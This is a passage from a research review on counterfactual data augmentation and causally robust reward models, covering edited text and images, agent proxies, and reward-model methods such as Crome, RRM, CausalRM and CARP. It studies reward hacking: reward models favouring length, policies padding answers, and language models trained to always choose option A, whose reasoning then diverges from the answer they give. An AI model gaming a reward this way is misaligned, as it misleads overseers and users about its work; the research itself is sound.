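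The sentence pairs contained a clear proxy, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits that revealed the label (supports, contradicts or neither). A classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 69% right, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. On pairs with an edited premise it got 15%, far worse than guessing, because the hypothesis was unchanged and the classifier kept giving the old answer, which was now wrong. Like the agent that runs past the coin, it consistently followed the proxy.

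Editing also leaves traces that a model can detect. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time, so a classifier could in principle learn a separate rule for each kind. The improvements on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that the classifiers did not mainly learn such rules.

### Edits that nobody made

Later results were less encouraging. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study in which edited sentence pairs did not improve generalization, and another in which edited questions helped only if they were much cheaper than new ones. To find out why, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' sentence edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, tested it on every type, and compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 unedited pairs.

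| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

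Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. The theory of incomplete edits predicts this pattern, since a feature that no edit changes looks irrelevant. Accuracy on deletions rose, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, and Joshi and He point out that this category is broad enough to include many of the others.

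In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, training with replaced words improved accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points on all five types of edit in the test. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that dataset were edits, whereas half of the sentence pairs were. The model may have kept learning the features that no edit touched from the many ordinary examples, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

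Joshi and He then kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, rose as the edits became more varied. Collecting more edits in the ordinary way did not have this effect. Above about 2,000 examples, unedited pairs gave better results on MNLI than the edited data, probably because new edits mostly repeated the old types.

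The effect also depended on the model. BERT scored about the same on MNLI when trained on edited data (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse with edited data (70.0% against 73.8%). A model that already generalizes well may have less to gain from a narrow set of edits and more to lose. An experiment with two small models doesn't show whether this holds for current ones, which are pretrained on vastly more text.

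Editors can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In the original pairs, a hypothesis containing "no" or "not" already usually contradicted its premise, and the edits made this more common. On MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "supports". Models trained on either dataset scored below 10% on a test designed to expose reliance on shared words, so the test could not show whether the edits had increased that reliance.

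One response was to change the training method rather than the edits. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) added two constraints to training. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data. The other encourages the model to represent the irrelevant parts of a sentence similarly before and after editing. Together, the constraints improved out-of-distribution performance by 1.0% to 5.9%. Fan and colleagues expect the edits alone to work better for sentiment than for more complex tasks, because a review's sentiment depends on fewer features and an editor is likely to change most of them.

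### Clinical notes in another writer's style

Feder and colleagues edit clinical notes to change the writer's style, a spurious attribute, while preserving the label. If a hospital sends patients with a certain condition to a certain doctor, a classifier can learn to diagnose the condition from the doctor's writing style. It may then fail at another hospital, where different people write the notes.

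Ideally, the training data would contain each note as every caregiver would have written it. But copying a caregiver's style is risky, because what caregivers write also depends on which patients they see. A doctor who mostly sees people with high blood pressure may always record blood pressure, and a model imitating that doctor could invent a reading for someone else's patient. The researchers therefore match patients who have similar medications and laboratory results.

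Their method for clinical notes is based on difference-in-differences, a standard technique in causal inference. It uses a note from earlier in the patient's stay to estimate the discharge summary that caregiver *c* would have written:

- estimated summary by *c* = patient's earlier note + (summary by *c* for a similar patient − that patient's earlier note)

The addition works because a language model has turned each note into a list of numbers. Suppose a patient's earlier note is (2, 1). A similar patient's earlier note, by the same caregiver, was (3, 1), and Dr Lee's summary for that patient was (3, 4). The change was (0, 3), and adding it to (2, 1) gives (2, 4) as the estimate of Dr Lee's summary for the first patient. This assumes that similar patients' notes would have changed in the same way.

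Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on a large hospital database and tested them on notes from elsewhere. For identifying medical conditions, adding notes generated with causal guidance raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. These gains were substantially larger than those from reweighting or invariance penalties. Notes generated without causal guidance were the only addition that helped on the original database, but they did worse than reweighting and the penalties on the outside notes.

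The researchers also compare the amount of data that rewriting and reweighting need. Reweighting needs no model of anyone's style, but it relies on a few heavily weighted cases. In standard theory, the data it needs grows with the average squared weight. For the 1,000 reviews in the earlier example, where 50 went against the pattern, that average is about 5.3, so reweighting would need roughly five times as much data for the same guarantee. (The published formula has the two distributions the wrong way round and gives 1.8. It would stay at or below 2 here even if no review went against the pattern, when reweighting is impossible.)

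The weakness in the guarantee for rewriting is a term for how far the rewritten notes are from what the other caregivers would really have written. Collecting more patients does not by itself reduce this term, so with enough data, reweighting should overtake inaccurate rewriting. In a simulation, though, this happened only when the rewriting was very poor. When the correlation was strong, edits that moved the spurious feature only about a fifth of the correct distance still outperformed reweighting.

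### An editor who guesses

Even a careful editor can produce a biased set of edits. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* uses the term "context-guessing machine" for any editor, human or software, that chooses the most likely explanation of a text before changing it. In its example, a review's tone depends on whether the reviewer is straightforward or sarcastic.

| Reviewer | Share of reviewers | Tone if they liked the product | Tone if they disliked it |
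|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic | 10% | Neutral | Positive |

Suppose half of each group liked the product. An editor who assumes that positive reviews are sincere is then right nine times out of ten, but never produces the neutral rewrites that the sarcastic reviews need. Asking for more edits does not help if the editor makes the same guess each time.

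Exact counterfactuals account for every background condition consistent with the text, such as sincerity or sarcasm. An editor that guesses the most likely sentiment considers only the conditions that fit that guess. It can miss valid rewrites but never adds extra ones, so the classifier may learn a weaker invariance than intended. The paper proves that this happens in some cases.

The sarcasm example is strictly one of these cases only if the data contain no neutral reviews. In the table, only sarcastic reviewers who liked the product write neutral reviews, so the editor would correctly guess the context of a neutral review and rewrite it in a positive tone. This would teach the classifier to treat the two tones alike. But only 5% of reviews are neutral, so a small or selective dataset might contain few of them. The general result does not depend on this example, because the paper's proof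 uses a separate linear one.

### Letting language models find and make the edits

By 2025, language models could do much of the rewriting for which Kaushik and colleagues had paid crowd workers. This also allowed looser edits. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A language model breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).
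2. Several classifiers trained on the original data each identify the words that most affect their answers. The system treats words chosen by a majority as relevant to the label, and words chosen by only a minority as spurious.
3. The language model changes the triples with relevant words to fit a different label, and keeps those with spurious words.
4. The system shuffles the remaining triples and deletes a few, and the language model turns the result back into text.

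The rewritten text can differ from the original in many ways, so it is not strictly a counterfactual. Jin and colleagues accept this in exchange for variety. They acknowledge that the triples lose some of the original meaning, which could introduce new spurious patterns, and they did not check the triples' accuracy in detail.

The vote is meant to avoid relying on one classifier's peculiarities. When the researchers listed the five most important words for each of four models, a word appeared on all four lists in fewer than 10% of film reviews. But classifiers trained on the same data can rely on the same proxy. If most of them treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review, CoBA would class the word as relevant and could rewrite it along with the verdict, preserving the correlation. A designer who already suspects a word can add it to the spurious list by hand. Jin and colleagues did this with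 gendered words, and a score for gender bias in BERT fell from 58.6 to 51.4, where 50 is ideal.

CoBA's other results are harder to interpret. It raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews edited by people from 52.3% to 87.2%, but the low starting point probably exaggerates the improvement. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored 88.3% on edited reviews after training on 19,000 ordinary ones. When Jin and colleagues trained on film reviews and tested on another collection, CoBA scored 83.2, where guessing would score 50. A language-model method that ignores spurious correlations scored 83.0. The difference was larger on Yelp reviews, where CoBA scored 74.0 and the other method 71.6. Much of the benefit may therefore come from more varied text, and less of it from breaking correlations.

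Two other systems start by looking for suspicious patterns in the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) ranks two-word phrases by how strongly they go with one label. Language models then make small changes to the text that reverse the label but keep the phrase, and other models check the results. This method can find only proxies that are phrases. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and suggests patterns that should not matter, including structural ones. For each pattern, it also writes a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. A separate model makes counterfactual edits to check whether a classifier uses the pattern. This approach could catch a proxy that every classifier shares, if the language model suggests it.

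### Asking a teacher what an image edit changed

For images, a classifier's own mistakes can guide the choice of edits. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced this method. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language.) It repeats four steps:

1. An image generator makes a realistic change to a training image that causes the classifier to change its answer.
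2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged dataset.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, applied the method to microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries. The layers of cells around a follicle determine whether it is "primordial" or "growing", but growing follicles are usually larger, and size matched the class in 82% of the 1,507 images. If enlarging a primordial follicle changes the classifier's prediction to "growing", the teacher sees that the cell layers are the same, and the enlarged image is added to the training data with the label "primordial". Average accuracy over the four combinations of class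 and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best alternative reached 79.8%, and a reweighting method reached 73.3%.

The teacher must recognize the class but need not know that size is the proxy. Label-preserving edits normally require knowing the spurious feature, but this method makes them using knowledge of the relevant one. It also worked on artificial tasks where the proxy matched the label in every training image, a setting in which reweighting cannot work.

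However, the teacher in most of these experiments was another classifier, trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. A designer who had such data could train on it directly. Bender and colleagues did test a human teacher successfully, but only on simple images of squares. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, which confirms that the teacher's judgements mattered. The results also depended on the image generator. On slides of possible tumours, their preferred generator raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three others left it unchanged or lowered it.

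Generating each image was also slow, taking about 50 seconds. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) cut this to about a fiftieth of a second for the simplest images. Their system changes an image along directions it has already learned, such as hair colour, so a teacher can judge each direction once instead of judging every image.

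They report results as *gain*, which Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, define as the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that a correction closes:

- gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

For the squares, judging whole directions worked as well as judging every image, with a gain of about 80% in both cases. For hair colour, it reduced the gain from 33% to 21%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and one judgement could wrongly admit or reject many images.

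The system also found that a classifier distinguishing freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down the railway tracks, a shortcut nobody had planted. Correcting this raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which is 22% fewer errors. The test is weak because it included only 45 cars with tracks, and the original classifier had misjudged two of them. In another test, the researchers arranged the training data so that a jet of water indicated which boats were fireboats, and the system correctly ranked the jet as the most important direction.

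### From classifiers to agents

Agents probably also need varied edits. A designer who always moves the coin onto a ledge lets a CoinRun agent use ledges as a new proxy for the coin, much as the crowd workers strengthened the link between "not" and contradiction. Joshi and He's results suggest moving the coin in several ways and reserving at least one of those ways for testing.

A simulator with a correct reward function can also replace the teacher, and searching for high-regret levels already does something similar. For a robot that learns from demonstrations, a person or another model would have to judge each change, with the same risk of mistakes.

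Editing one image is not enough for an agent, because its actions change what it sees next. If someone moves the coin in one recorded frame, they also have to move it to match in every later frame. If the agent then turns towards the coin, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the agent would see, so someone has to simulate or record the new path.

An agent's actions can also make a proxy reappear. A diagnosis does not alter the style of the note it came from, but in the dashboard light example, braking turns the light on. Suppose that on an empty road, a policy brakes by mistake 1% of the time when the light is off and 90% of the time when it is on. In recordings of a good driver on an empty road, the light is almost always off, so the policy's error rate is about 1%. When the policy drives, each mistake turns the light on and usually leads to another, so the policy brakes about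 9% of the time. If training on edited recordings reduced the 90% to 50%, needless braking would fall to about 2%, although the error rate on the original recordings would hardly change.

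## Rewriting answer pairs for reward models

A programmer can write a correct reward function for a video game, but not for "a good answer to any question". Developers of language models therefore often train a *reward model*, which learns to score answers from examples of human or machine preferences. Each example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two scores gives the probability that one answer is better:

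- P(A is better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A language model, the policy, then trains to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned a proxy such as length, it rewards the policy for that proxy. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred answers are the longer ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by counting words. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that training with a more robust reward model made a policy's answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate by 7%.

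### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

Researchers usually call this problem *reward hacking*. It needs a different fix from goal misgeneralization, although Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) equate the two in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*.

Suppose the preference data mostly contain questions that call for detail, so that better answers are usually longer. The reward model may learn to score answers by their length. A policy that pads its answers then gets high scores.

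Alternatively, the reward model may learn to score quality correctly. If the policy trains on the same questions, longer answers still tend to score higher, so the policy may learn to write at length whatever the question. If it then writes three paragraphs when asked for the capital of France and gets a low score, that is goal misgeneralization.

A designer can distinguish these cases by checking how the reward model scores padded answers to simple questions. If the reward model scores them highly, it needs different training data. If it scores them poorly but the policy keeps writing them, the policy needs different training questions, including some for which a short answer is best.

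### One question through Crome

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present Crome, a method that adds counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data. They started with about 60,000 preference pairs and used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, to edit the answers. One of their example prompts is a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Both answers list greenhouse gases and land-use changes. The preferred answer explains that the gases trap heat, but the rejected one omits this and refers to a nonexistent "Table 1".

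1. **List the attributes that should matter.** The editor reads the question and both answers, then names five attributes and their weights. Here it chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). It also lists what raises or lowers each one. For format, this includes having clear column headings.

2. **Edit one attribute at a time.** The editor makes five worse versions of the preferred answer and five better versions of the rejected one. To reduce accuracy, it wrote that the gases "make the sky brighter". To reduce format, it removed the table, and to reduce conciseness, it added padding. The original preferred answer should beat each of its worse versions, and each improved version should beat the original rejected answer.

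3. **Check the edits.** A language model judges whether each edit clearly changed the intended attribute and nothing else. It passed nine of these ten edits and failed an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise.

4. **Add ties.** The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them equally good. For instance, it could present the original global warming answer and its padded version as answers to "How do I become an electrician?" Neither is any use, so the reward model should not favour the longer one.

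5. **Filter the pairs.** A reward model trained only on the original data estimates the probability that the first answer is better. The target is 1 if it should win, 0 if it should lose and 0.5 for a tie. The method keeps a pair if the estimate is more than 0.2 from the target.

6. **Train the final model.** The original and remaining new pairs together come to about 3.5 times the original data.

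With invented probabilities, the filter might work like this:

| Pair | Target | Estimate | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original against the version with the false mechanism | 1 | 0.90 | No |
| Original against the padded version | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| The same two answers under the electrician question | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

This reward model already recognizes the false mechanism but has a preference for length, so the filter keeps the pairs that could correct it.

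If *d* is the difference between two scores, the training loss for a pair is

- −log σ(d), when the first answer should win
- −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], when the answers should tie.

The second expression is smallest when *d* is 0. (The published formula puts an extra minus sign before it, which would reward large differences between tied answers.)

Crome needs a list of causal attributes for each question, which a language model supplies, but it doesn't need a list of spurious ones. Which attributes are causal can differ between questions. Format is often spurious, but it is causal here because the user asked for a table.

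### What a tie can teach

Editing the causal attributes does not by itself remove a preference for length. Suppose the score is w_q · quality + w_l · length. If an edit lowers quality and leaves length unchanged, the length terms cancel in the score difference, so the pair gives no direct evidence about w_l. If the edit also shortens the answer, the pair may strengthen the preference for length. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, every version of Crome with ties did better than the version with only causal edits.

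RRM, the earlier method that Liu and colleagues developed, gets ties without any editing. It combines each question with its own two answers and the four answers to two other randomly chosen questions. These six answers form 15 pairs, 14 of them new, and simple rules supply the labels:

- If only one answer belongs to the question, it wins.
- If neither does, they tie.

RRM ranks even an originally rejected answer above a good answer to another question. It doesn't need a list of spurious features or causal attributes, but it assumes that rejected answers are acceptable responses to their own questions.

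Training on these pairs may not remove the influence of features that do not depend on the question, although Liu and colleagues state that it does. For example, a reward model could give every off-topic answer 0 and every on-topic answer 10, plus a bonus of up to 1 for length. Its scores would match all the added labels, but it would still score the longer of two on-topic answers higher. Training a network not to use length in off-topic answers may also reduce its reliance on length elsewhere, but the labels do not require this.

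The same gap affects Crome's ties. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, so it can still reward them in relevant answers. The researchers also tried ties under the original question, rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content but keep its own style. This version did best on a test of irrelevant changes to wording, while ties under unrelated questions did best on a general test. They chose unrelated questions for their main method, partly because the rewritten answers did not perfectly match the content of the preferred ones.

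### What the new pairs improved

The main benchmark, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. A second, reWordBench, applies changes such as paraphrasing, typing errors and added quotation marks to the same material. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed reWordBench because its creators had not released it. The table gives the accuracy of reward models that are based on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. For the last column, a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, did the editing.

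| Test | Original data | RRM | Crome | Crome, weaker editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.2% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 68.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 83.5% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% | 67.9% |

On held-out pairs from the original dataset, training with Crome gave slightly lower accuracy than training on the original data alone (74.0% against 74.6%), as the linear model would predict.

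The researchers tried three base models and two types of reward model. Crome had a higher RewardBench average than RRM in all six combinations, by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. RRM did better on difficult chat in three of the six.

In another test, a fixed language model wrote 32 answers to each question and each reward model picked one. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

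The results were less favourable when the reward models selected answers to harmful requests. With two candidate answers, 32.2% of these requests got a harmful response with Crome, compared with 32.8% with the reward model trained on the original data. With 32 candidates, the shares rose to 39.4% and 42.1%. Crome led to fewer harmful responses than the other reward models, but selecting from more candidates still made such responses more common.

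Selecting answers does not train a policy, but the 2026 conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also reports significant gains for policies trained with DPO, a method that adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues had earlier used DPO to compare RRM with an ordinary reward model, and the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% with the ordinary model to 52.5% with RRM. This is good evidence that a better reward model improves what a policy writes, but neither test distinguishes errors in the reward from errors in the goal the policy learned.

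### How much depends on the editor

In the global warming example, the preferred answer says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, which causes warming. The padded version repeats this, then adds that the sunlight trees would have absorbed is "reflected back, causing warming". The edit was supposed to change only conciseness, but it introduced a contradiction, and the checker passed it. The original statement is also doubtful, because cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest does. Crome still treats the original answer as the accurate one when it creates the less accurate version.

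The attributes also overlap, although the prompt asks for mutually exclusive ones. The editor listed the same item, explaining how each cause leads to warming, under accuracy, completeness and clarity. To reduce clarity, it deleted those explanations, which also made the answer shorter and less complete.

Filtering may concentrate labeling errors. The filter keeps pairs that the first reward model ranks differently from their labels, and a good reward model will do this when a label is wrong. The checker therefore has to catch these errors before the filter runs.

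Leaving out an attribute may do less harm in Crome than an incomplete edit does in ordinary classification, because Crome's labels compare two answers. If both are equally polite, the pair provides no direct evidence about politeness, and the model can still learn to value it from the original preferences. But ties can weaken the model's preference for attributes that matter whatever the question, because a polite answer and an insulting one are labeled a tie when both are paired with an unrelated question.

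Shared biases are harder to detect. If the editor treats a confident tone as clarity, it could list clarity as an attribute, try to make answers clearer by making them sound more confident, and approve the results. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, so the editor and the reward model may have similar biases. With Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, Crome still did better than RRM, but only by 1.1 and 2.6 points for the two types of reward model. This is some evidence that the benefit is not limited to Google's models, but it does not rule out biases common to both companies' models.

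Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits can add noise, and that Crome may not protect against entirely new kinds of spurious feature. They cite the results with the weaker editor to answer the concern that Crome simply passes on the editor's knowledge. Crome still did better than RRM with that editor, which supports their answer, but its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, which supports the concern. The two main baselines contained no data from Gemini, so a stricter test would give a baseline the same number of ordinary answer pairs written and labelled by Gemini.

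The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the attributes more cautiously, as those the language model "deems to be" causally relevant. People could supply the attributes instead. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the reasons that accompany preferences to train the reward model. Their method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions changed, but it needs feedback that includes reasons.

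### Changing the model instead of the data

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, without adding training pairs. It calculates the score from the causal part alone. Training also fits a second predictor to infer the preference from the non-causal part, and changes the representation to make this predictor fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation.

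CausalRM needs no list of causal or spurious features, but without one it may treat length as causal. In confounded data, length predicts preference, so making the non-causal part useless for prediction pushes length out of it. The need to reconstruct the original representation may then push length into the causal part. Yang and colleagues prove that the method can identify the causal part if the spurious features vary across several environments and the causal part does not vary with them. However, the training objective does not compare environments, and the researchers acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone remains an open problem.

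Despite the theoretical objection, the second predictor helped in their experiments. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in the test. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. Removing the second predictor lowered CausalRM's accuracy on this test by 3.3 points.

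They also tested the models with label-changing edits, replacing only the correct final answer in a mathematical solution with a wrong one. CausalRM gave the edited solution a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. Policies trained by reinforcement learning with CausalRM solved 89.6% of problems from other collections, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best alternative.

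CARP takes a different approach. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from an answer. They use four answers to each question, so that the decoder learns what the answers share and ignores differences in style. A poor reconstruction suggests that the answer has strayed from the question. In effect, the method changes the reward to

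- new reward = ordinary reward − k · reconstruction error

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. CARP also needs neither list. It assumes that good answers make the question easy to recover.

The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It could not distinguish preferred from rejected answers, so it seems to measure something separate from the preferences. With CARP, the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate did not change.

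Staying on topic is itself only a proxy for quality. An answer claiming that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter is false, but the question would still be easy to recover from it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may reward relevant but wrong answers. The method also reduced accuracy on safety from 89.7% to 88.2%, since a refusal may contain little information about the harmful request. Switching off the penalty in extreme cases only partly solved this.

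| Method | Needs a list of spurious features? | Needs a list of causal attributes? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | No | Yes, from a language model | The editor can change one attribute at a time |
| RRM | No | No | On-topic answers are better than off-topic ones |
| CausalRM | No | No | Training can separate causal from spurious features |
| CARP | No | No | Good answers reveal their questions |

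### What other groups found

The published scores do not show which method is best, because the researchers used different training data and base models. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues included Crome in their main comparisons.

More outside evidence supports RRM. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found that its use of answers from other questions was effective. Lu and colleagues also reproduced RRM, though they had to change how it handled ties to suit their type of reward model. It raised overall accuracy from 83.2% to 85.9% with the larger of their two base models, and from 72.5% to 75.5% with the smaller, compared with 74.5% for CARP.

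But RRM lowered accuracy on safety from 89.7% to 81.0% with the larger model and from 83.2% to 68.9% with the smaller. Srivastava and colleagues found a smaller drop with one type of reward model and an improvement with the other. One possible cause of the drops is that RRM labels any on-topic answer as better than one borrowed from another question. If the on-topic answer gives harmful instructions and the borrowed one is a refusal, RRM labels the harmful answer as better, even though the refusal would suit both questions.

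A newer benchmark suggests that reward models still have many such weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and found severe failures on specific types. Its remedy uses a small set of good and hacked answers to find the directions in a reward model's internal representation associated with hacking, then removes the score's dependence on them. This improved robustness without further training, but it requires examples of the hacks.

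## Adding the new data before or after the proxy is learned

A designer may discover only after training that a model has learned a proxy. In the CoinRun and cheese experiments, researchers included the distinguishing levels from the start and trained each agent from scratch. Retraining a large model from scratch may be too expensive, so it matters whether such data can repair a model that already pursues the proxy. There is less evidence on this, and most of it comes from language models.

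### Always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a fairly direct test in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 of them. A model earned reward for choosing the right option and for using the required format. In the biased version of the data, the right option was always A. Every reward was correct, but a model could choose the right option either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

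Other copies of the models were trained on the same questions with the options shuffled. Shuffling is a strict counterfactual edit because the question and the four options stay the same, but the right answer moves and its letter changes to match. About three quarters of the shuffled questions are distinguishing cases, since a model that always chooses A gets them wrong.

All the models then answered 135 new questions with shuffled options. Biased training often led the smaller models to choose A more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A on 94% of questions. If a quarter of the right answers are A, a model that chooses A that often can score at most 31%, so Llama was probably right on most of the questions where it chose another letter.

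The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate after the same biased training, possibly because a model that already solves nearly every problem gains little extra reward by switching to "always A". Size alone did not determine which models were susceptible.

### Right reasoning, wrong letter

One test question asks how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. A Qwen2.5-3B model with biased training correctly worked out prices of $11 and $9 and a difference of $2, which was option D. It then chose option A, which was 3.

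Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling*. They measured it with a program that checked whether the final number in the reasoning was the correct answer, and with a language model that judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the program found decoupling on 19% of test questions and the judge on 66%, compared with 0% and 6% after shuffled training. The two measures differ so much that the exact rate is uncertain. But a model that always chooses A gets about 75% of the questions wrong, so by the judge's count, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned correctly on most of the questions it missed.

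This is unusually direct evidence that a model kept its skill while following a proxy. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so training did not require the reasoning and the answer to agree. The order of training may also have contributed. The models first practised giving only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. They could have learned to choose A before they had any written reasoning to base the choice on.

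### Shuffling the options later

The researchers then gave the biased models 200 more training steps on shuffled questions. The table shows how often the judge found correct reasoning with a wrong answer on the maths test.

| Model | Shuffled from the start | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

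The late repair worked completely for one of these models and partly for the other two. It was less successful outside maths. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B models chose answer A 24–32% of the time after shuffled training and 72–80% after biased training. Two of the three repaired models still chose A about 84% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when it was option B, so the model was responding to the option's position rather than its content. After the repair, the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. With so few samples, the drop could be due to chance, and a single prompt is weak evidence about other moral questions.

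The shuffled questions covered only maths in both cases. Models trained on them from the start did not develop a strong preference for A in other subjects. In models that were given them later, the preference had already spread, and the new data provided no direct evidence against it outside maths. Narrow data may therefore be enough to keep a model from learning a proxy, but not to remove the proxy everywhere once the model has learned it.

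A lack of exploration could also slow retraining once the model has learned the proxy. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose it samples eight responses from a model that chooses A 99% of the time, as Qwen2.5-1.5B did on the maths test. All eight will be A about 92% of the time. When that happens, they all get the same reward for their choice, which gives the model no push away from A. More than 200 steps might have helped, but the experiment does not show how many would be enough.

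### Goals that outlast their training

Brown and Young's maze experiments show in more detail how an earlier goal affects later learning. They extended their set of agents to 298 by adding training runs with a *distractor*, an object that has no effect on the reward. They tested the new agents on the same pairs of objects as before.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already succeed in the second stage by going to red things.

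This does not show that counterfactual data fails when added late, because the analysis of persistence covered only agents trained without distractors. Their second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so an agent that still valued blue diamonds lost no reward.

To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent by a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, each feature has a value, and the value *v* of an object is the sum of the values of its features. When there is only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). Training moves *v* towards a target of 1/τ, where a smaller τ means that agents pursue their training goal more reliably. If *w* lists the current values and φ marks which features the object has, training on that object gives

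- new w = w + ((1/τ − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

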